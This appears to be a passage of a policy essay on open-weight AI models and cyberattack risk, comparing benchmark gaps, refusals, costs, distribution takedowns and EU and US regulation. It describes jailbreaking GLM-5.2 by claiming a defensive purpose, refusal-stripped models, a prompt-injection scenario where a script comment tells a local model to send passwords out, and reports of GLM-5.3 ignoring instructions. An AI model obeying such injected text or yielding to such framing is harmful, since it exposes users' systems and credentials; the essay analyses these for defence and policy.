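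On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

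Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found a similar lag of about 5.7 months between open-weight models and the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of tasks leading models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of one doubling period would mean that open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

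In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Epoch counts back from the present, so its figure grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears. AISI compares release dates instead, so Epoch's figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened since July. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so by AISI's method it was roughly four to six months behind. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

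#### What a few months can mean

A model can be only a short time behind another and still be much less capable. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
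|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploit tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Whole attack completed | Not reported | 1 of 10 attempts | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

Full code execution, the most serious result an exploit can achieve, lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits or the network attack. The US models again ran without their system-level safeguards, so the difference between the last two columns is roughly what refusals can keep from an attacker.

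Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but this offers limited reassurance because an attacker with a local model can keep trying. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert someone on a real network, but the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A simple calculation shows when refusals matter. Suppose a hosted model completes an attack with probability h if it helps, and the service refuses with probability r. An open-weight model completes the attack with probability o and never refuses. An attacker who picks the better option succeeds with probability

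max(h(1 − r), o).

Without refusals, a stronger hosted model would give the attacker a probability h of success. Refusals can therefore lower the attacker's chance of success by at most h − o. With h = 0.7 for the best US model and o = 0.1 for Kimi K3, the maximum reduction is 0.6, which refusals achieve once r reaches 1 − o/h, or about 86%. Beyond that point, the attacker does better by switching to Kimi K3, so stricter refusals stop no more attacks but still burden defenders. Where the open-weight model is as good as the hosted one, refusals don't lower the attacker's chance at all. The calculation allows only one attempt and ignores the risk of being caught, but it shows why Saxe's argument is stronger for routine attacks than for the hardest ones.

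#### How quickly the difference shrank

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A month after that warning, GLM-5.3 came close to both models. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, though Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 five points lower. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

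Refusals may also help preserve the gap. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced attack techniques out of the copied answers, which would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. If so, refusals hinder even attackers who never use Claude, an effect missing from Saxe's argument.

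The evidence for this is circumstantial. Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on security. Any such protection looks temporary, because Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test about three months later.

### What an attack costs

Open-weight models are cheaper as well as harder to restrict. AISI compared each of two open-weight models with a closed model of similar ability on the short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

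| Model | Full run on the simulated network | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The difference between $85 and $46 for a single victim would matter little to a ransomware gang. For a thousand victims, though, Opus would cost about $85,000 and DeepSeek about $1,200. The cheaper model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also achieved less on the network than even the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

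These figures use the prices that developers advertise for their own APIs, but an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware instead. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is stronger but easier to run privately because it is smaller. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2. Compressed to four bits each, its weights fill 160 gigabytes, which would fit on three 80-gigabyte GPUs with room for working space.

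### Which models attackers use

Attackers have used hosted models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Claude despite the prospect of monitoring. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that criminals also trade in stolen API keys, which suggests that some will pay for access to hosted models.

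Saxe's explanation is that attackers had no good alternative to hosted services until June 2026. On those services they had to keep replacing fake accounts, and the provider's logs could later reveal their methods and targets. He thinks this limited their use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed the problem because it was the first open-weight model that people widely considered capable of long tasks.

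Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some only had to claim that they were protecting their company. These discussions show interest in the model, but not necessarily a move to running it locally. A copy with its refusals removed doesn't need a jailbreak, so at least some of these hackers were probably using the original model, perhaps through an API. Baker added that much of the AI-made malware found so far was not very good, because few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

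In an October 2026 break-in, an attacker with suspected links to China took control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Israeli security firm Dream recovered files from the attacker. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and an attack tool called aiscan, set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped to write them.

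This attacker apparently kept both hosted and open-weight models available instead of choosing one, though even that is uncertain. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its presence doesn't prove that Claude answered any requests. DeepSeek's and Kimi's models can be used through APIs as well as downloaded, so the attacker may not have run anything locally.

Reports from AI companies cannot establish whether refusals still hinder attackers, because each company sees only its own users. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans but not the attackers who never open one, and no provider sees how people use a model they have downloaded. Published cases therefore overrepresent hosted models. Even if companies reported no attacks with local models, that would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

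The companies' reports are more informative about what attackers do with AI. Saxe reads the work of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as evidence that AI has mostly improved existing methods, especially reconnaissance and deceiving people. The security writer Adrian Sanabria came to a similar view in September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He saw attackers using AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack, but little sign that they commonly used it to create zero-days, which are exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. He suspects that most criminals can still get by with years-old flaws. If so, refusals of advanced exploit work hinder only a small number of ambitious groups, though these could do the most damage.

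### The flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 a run of serious vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October", made the dispute more urgent. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let an attacker who had not logged in run code on almost any server that uses the programming language PHP. Companies and governments took websites offline while they waited for a fix.

It is well established that AI helped defenders find PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI presented this as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious, saying that it had used only generally available models and that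 knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

Calif's account doesn't quite fit either side's position. Hosted models helped defenders find the flaw first, as Saxe would hope. But an attacker who knew PHP equally well might have found it with the same model, unless the service had refused. It is unclear whether refusals were reduced for Calif's audit.

AI's role in the rest of the wave is harder to establish. A flaw in GitLab, a widely used system for storing code, dated from 2014 and got the maximum severity score, but it is unclear whether AI helped find it. The disruption is also a poor measure of successful attacks. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, notes that 32 British government services went offline mostly as a precaution.

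These events led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to re-examine his claim, made a few weeks earlier, that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He had expected a leak to cause more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out.

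In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits to being nervous. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive change he expects in how the industry maintains software, and he gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability. He also stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

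The events of October are consistent with Lambert's argument, since defenders using hosted models made the discoveries in which AI is known to have played a role. But it was still early to judge GLM-5.3's effects, and private use of a downloaded model would leave few public traces. Lambert's argument also concerns models at about the level of Mythos Preview, so it does not show that attackers could do little with today's best hosted models if those models stopped refusing.

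### Which side uses the lead better

Saxe believes that defenders have fixed flaws found with leading models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. Clem Delangue is also optimistic about defence. He told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

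PHP2Shell shows how quickly a lead can run out. Calif found the first flaw in August and PHP released its patches on 21 October, so seven to twelve weeks passed before anyone could install the fix, a large part of a four-to-seven-month lead. On 25 October, four days after the patches, Dream observed its attacker using a custom-built exploit for one company's firewall software, combined with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Defenders had known about everything this attack needed, but the 25 servers were still vulnerable.

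Open-source projects often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this interval to attack Firefox. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt and only information that was public when the targeted version of Firefox came out.

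GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could lose files from their computer just by opening the malicious page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacking the latest versions also required a second, unpublished flaw, so the model did more than read fixes. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which has since repaired it.

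The $1,000 understates what a beginner would pay. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. It spent about as much on Google Chrome without success. Still, a well-funded gang could afford this and would not have to repeat the preparation for every version.

If defenders use hosted models to find thousands of flaws, they will also publish thousands of fixes, and each fix may help an attacker with an open-weight model find the flaw it repairs. Defenders' head start helps most where one organisation can update everybody at once. GitLab, for instance, had already patched the service it runs itself when it told customers with their own installations to update. Hospitals and small companies that maintain their own systems are more likely to fall behind, whichever models defenders used to find the flaws.

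### What monitoring adds to refusals

Saxe treats monitoring as a substitute for strict refusals. Monitoring can do things that a refusal cannot, such as reveal an attacker's targets in time to warn them. But he bases his inference that attackers avoid monitored services on a period when those services also refused requests. If the strongest models answered freely, more attackers might accept the risk of being watched, particularly those with stolen accounts or a government to protect them.

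Monitoring also makes refusals more effective, because a ban limits how often an attacker can try again. Suppose the service refuses 95% of attempts and the model completes 70% of the attacks it helps with. Each attempt then has a 3.5% chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, the attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success, but a ban after three attempts cuts this to 10%. Without refusals, the first attempt would succeed 70% of the time, and the service would have to detect the attack before it finished. Some automated attacks take only hours, so a human analyst may have little time to respond.

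Not every hosted service monitors its users closely. Epoch ran GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and its Firefox work met no refusals and triggered no safeguards. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise, but its actions were otherwise the same as a real attacker's. Z.ai's new screening and monitoring evidently either allowed the attack because of this description or failed to detect it. An attacker who wants to avoid Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring may therefore not need their own hardware, since an account with a less watchful host could be enough.

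## What can still be controlled after the weights are published?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can change or withdraw every copy. Companies and governments can still influence who distributes and hosts the model, what it can do inside an organisation, and how exposed its possible targets are. These measures don't stop a capable attacker from running a private copy, but some limit what the attacker can achieve.

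| Who acts | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Delay, change or cancel the release | Any copy after release |
| Distribution sites | Remove listings and suspend accounts | Copies that people have downloaded or posted elsewhere |
| Hosting companies | Screen requests and turn customers away | Copies on users' own machines |
| The organisation running the model | Restrict and record what its own copy does | Outsiders' copies |
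| Software makers and DNA suppliers | Fix flaws and reject dangerous orders | Systems nobody updates, and suppliers that do not screen |
| Governments | Impose duties on companies they can identify | Private copies and anonymous uploaders |

### The decision to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed them for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could evaluate the model in the meantime. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

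Ordinary customers may have had access to the model before its weights were published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the weights were still due, lists the model as available through Z.ai's API and through subscriptions from $18 a month. Attackers could have signed up too, but Z.ai could still tighten its filters and close their accounts at that stage.

Z.ai's published test results mostly concern the model's abilities. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), the company ran trials with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Axios credits Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all. The results show how well the models find flaws but are little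 evidence of how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse.

It is harder to establish what Z.ai changed during the delay. The company had said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. A hosted service can enforce that limit, but a downloaded model can't check who is using it, so the limit would hold after publication only if Z.ai had removed those functions from the public version. The model card published with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, contains no sign of this. It repeats the scores from the announcement, including 54.4% on ExploitBench, and includes no safety test results. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

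Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 11 days after announcing the model and three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, may have been released earlier, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes its weights as already released. The 320 billion parameters mentioned earlier belong to Flash. The full model has 753 billion, so a copy compressed to four bits needs about 377 gigabytes of memory, roughly the same as GLM-5.2.

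Before uploading the weights, Z.ai could have extended the delay, retrained the model, published only Flash or cancelled the release. Afterwards, it could offer a safer version but could not make anyone use it. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged this loss of control. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash. Many of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, but Z.ai could not recall even a few hundred independent copies.

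Important outside evidence came too late to affect the release decision. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's on 29 September. Delaying a release is more useful if outsiders finish their tests before the delay ends and the developer has said which results would stop the release. Z.ai does not appear to have set such conditions, or to have reported a worst-case test of altered copies like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

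A delay also gives software makers time to fix the flaws that early users find. Eleven days is short for this, since PHP took between seven and twelve weeks to patch the first PHP2Shell flaw. But Z.ai's partners had started before the announcement, so some makers probably had longer.

### Sites that distribute models

Most people who want an open-weight model, or a modified copy of one, get it from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models that a scan found there in November. The count relies on what uploaders call their models, so it probably misses some modified copies and includes others that are too weak to help an attacker. It also includes models made for purposes such as writing fiction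 or answering medical questions.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the wording in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas reads the policy as also allowing case-by-case action against material outside the listed categories. The company can therefore remove modified models, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose model with its refusals removed counts as "designed" for attacks.

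Hugging Face's enforcement so far does not settle this. In early October, it took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another modified GLM-5.3, which the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described a version that was also still available as built for offensive security, and claimed it had succeeded in tests of writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

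If whether a model is removed depends on its advertised purpose, uploaders can avoid removal by changing the description. Refusals that depend on a stated purpose have the same weakness.

Hugging Face acts faster when the file itself is malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, uploaded on 24 November, whose files stole credentials from anyone who loaded it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day. Malware that attacks whoever downloads it has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm, whereas a modified model might help a security team.

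Removing a listing does not affect copies that people already have, and anyone who has one can post it again. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced thousands of them to Hugging Face, where people had reposted them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that five infected models were downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available through Ollama. At least two of the five were advertised as "uncensored", so a defender looking for a model that refuses less should be careful about its source.

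Takedowns can still make modified models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everybody is different. Someone who lacks the skill or patience to modify a model might give up if their first search turned up nothing. No study appears to have measured how many people would give up.

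The same takedowns would hurt some legitimate users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks these benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for removing refusals, wants a compromise that lets users customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards.

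### Companies that host open-weight models

Many users of large open-weight models rent access from a host, which can screen requests and close accounts. But customers can switch to a less strict host or buy their own machines. None of the providers Epoch AI used refused its Firefox attacks.

Large American hosts do not necessarily test the models they offer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer.

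Developers have some influence over hosts through their licences. Z.ai lets almost anyone use GLM-5.3 freely, but a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review, and Z.ai decides what it covers. Flash has no such condition. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

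These terms constrain companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a criminal running a private copy can ignore them. GLM-5.3's threshold covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts, which are probably less likely to monitor their customers.

### The organisation that runs the model

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can rebuild many of the safeguards a hosted service would have provided. It can use a classifier to screen the model's inputs and outputs, log its actions, limit the files and commands it can use, and cut it off from the internet. These measures protect against employees' mistakes and against agents that go wrong or that an attacker has hijacked.

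Telling the model how to behave is a weak substitute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. Just Security reports that Chinese models have proved especially vulnerable to prompt injection. Its article argues for restricting those models, but it draws on a series of published CAISI tests.

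When the incident responder's local model reads a criminal's script, the script might contain a comment with an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address. A model that obeyed such comments 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of obeying at least one of 100 independent attempts. If the machine has no outside connection and no access to live passwords, the instruction fails even if the model obeys it. Unlike a trained refusal, permissions and isolation don't depend on the model recognising the danger.

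Classifiers can help block requests that the model has permission to carry out but that the organisation would rather it refused. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says that it matches models seven times its size. That comparison does not measure how many legitimate requests Shieldstral would block, so a security team should test it on past requests first.

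A local classifier could protect defenders without the over-refusal they meet on hosted services, because they write the rules themselves. A hospital might let its security staff analyse malware but block the same requests from other departments. It would have to keep those rules up to date and decide who may override them, since whoever administers the machine can switch the classifier off. Logs help uncover misuse of that access afterwards, if the administrator cannot delete them.

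None of this affects an outsider with the same weights. Even if a hospital makes its own copy of GLM-5.3 very safe, a ransomware gang can run another copy with no restrictions.

### Defences that work whatever model the attacker used

Once an organisation repairs a flaw, an exploit for it fails regardless of which model built it. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected models like Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase. Epoch's fastest Firefox attack with GLM-5.3 took 12 hours, so an organisation that installs updates once a month leaves attackers plenty of time.

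Faster patching can reduce the time a system is exposed to a new exploit. If an attacker starts building the exploit when the fix comes out, the system is exposed from the day the exploit is ready until the day its owner installs the fix. If the owner installs the fix first, the system is never exposed to that exploit.

| Time to install the fix | Exposure if the exploit takes half a day | Exposure if the exploit takes 10 days |
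|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29.5 days | 20 days |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 0 days |

If refusals force the attacker to work without AI, and the job takes ten days instead of half a day, the slow organisation's exposure falls by about a third. Installing the fix within a week cuts that exposure by more than three-quarters, even if the attacker has an unrestricted model. The organisation is fully protected only if it patches quickly and the attacker is slow.

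A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment, security cameras, door controls and building systems, because owners often don't know what they have installed and seldom patch it. Separating this equipment from the rest of the network may be more practical than patching it. Patching also doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

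Open-weight models can help to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai announced a programme called Open Source Shield alongside GLM-5.3. It will audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. Volunteer maintainers may benefit the most because they can rarely pay for an audit. They still have to check and fix what the model finds, which is a lot of work for 2,436 vulnerabilities.

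Screening DNA orders is a comparable barrier in biology. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A supplier can compare the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and, if it matches one, check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. This works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a hosted model, a modified local one or a textbook.

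Screening DNA orders fails if the customer finds a supplier that does not screen, makes the DNA in-house, or disguises the sequence well enough. Hosted models can refuse to help disguise a sequence, but suppliers need checks that still work when an attacker uses a model that does not refuse. Screening also does not stop someone from obtaining a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory.

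### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that uploading weights to Hugging Face can be enough to bring a model within the Act's scope. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from many duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

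The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate is six operations per token for each parameter active at a time. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so a model of this design would pass the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10)). The threshold is a crude guide to danger, because Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by training the same base model further, which probably took much less computing power than the original training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, but only once it is aware of the model.

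A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. De Gregorio examined its third draft, from early 2025, and found that it suited closed models better than open ones. Its measures to protect weights from theft serve no purpose once the weights are published, and a developer cannot monitor copies that run on other people's machines. He recommends controls on specific dangerous capabilities that tests have demonstrated, so that a developer could still publish the rest of a model.

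The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer can comply by switching off the service if the model is hosted, but if the weights are open, it can take down its own listing and stop supporting the model while copies remain in use. The Act can therefore do most to prevent misuse of open weights before they are released, by requiring tests that might lead the developer to delay release.

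### The argument in the United States

American policy has so far focused more on closed models. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the White House was reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk under a new voluntary framework, which apparently did not yet cover open models. The developers with the most safeguards therefore faced the most scrutiny. The administration was also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

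David Sacks objects to limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. His objection is strongest where an attacker can download the Chinese model, because the limit then takes a tool away from American defenders and customers away from American companies without stopping the attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Sacks cited a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That is one developer's account, but it resembles what happened at Hugging Face.

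Taken literally, his principle would still allow some limits. In July the leading American models could complete exploits that Kimi K3 could not, so refusing that work did withhold a capability, at least until a better open-weight model came out. The principle also makes American safeguards depend on the least cautious developer abroad, since each lax Chinese release would justify removing another American limit.

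People who want tighter rules on open weights mainly argue that a release can't be undone, because a company can patch a hosted model but not copies that other people control. Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Three days after GLM-5.3's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably accelerate the threat significantly. OpenAI sells a closed alternative, and Sacks accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

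Z.ai answers that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control access to them. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to openness because many of these defenders would struggle to qualify for verified access.

An American ban on Chinese models would not remove the copies already in the country. Just Security opposes an immediate ban for this reason and suggests that CAISI test the models and publish the results quickly. It estimates that an adequate testing programme would cost about $60 million a year. Cloud companies could adopt the resulting standards voluntarily, and government contracts could later require them.

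The Commerce Department could then use its powers over foreign technology to stop American firms from hosting particular Chinese models. It used them in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. A hosting ban would be fairly easy to enforce against large cloud companies and would make the models less convenient for ordinary businesses. It would also affect defenders who rent GLM-5.2 because they cannot afford the hardware, while a foreign attacker could keep using a host abroad.

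Just Security also proposes making the next Chinese models harder to build, through tighter export controls on chips and sanctions on companies that copy American models' answers. These measures could slow later releases but would have no effect on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.
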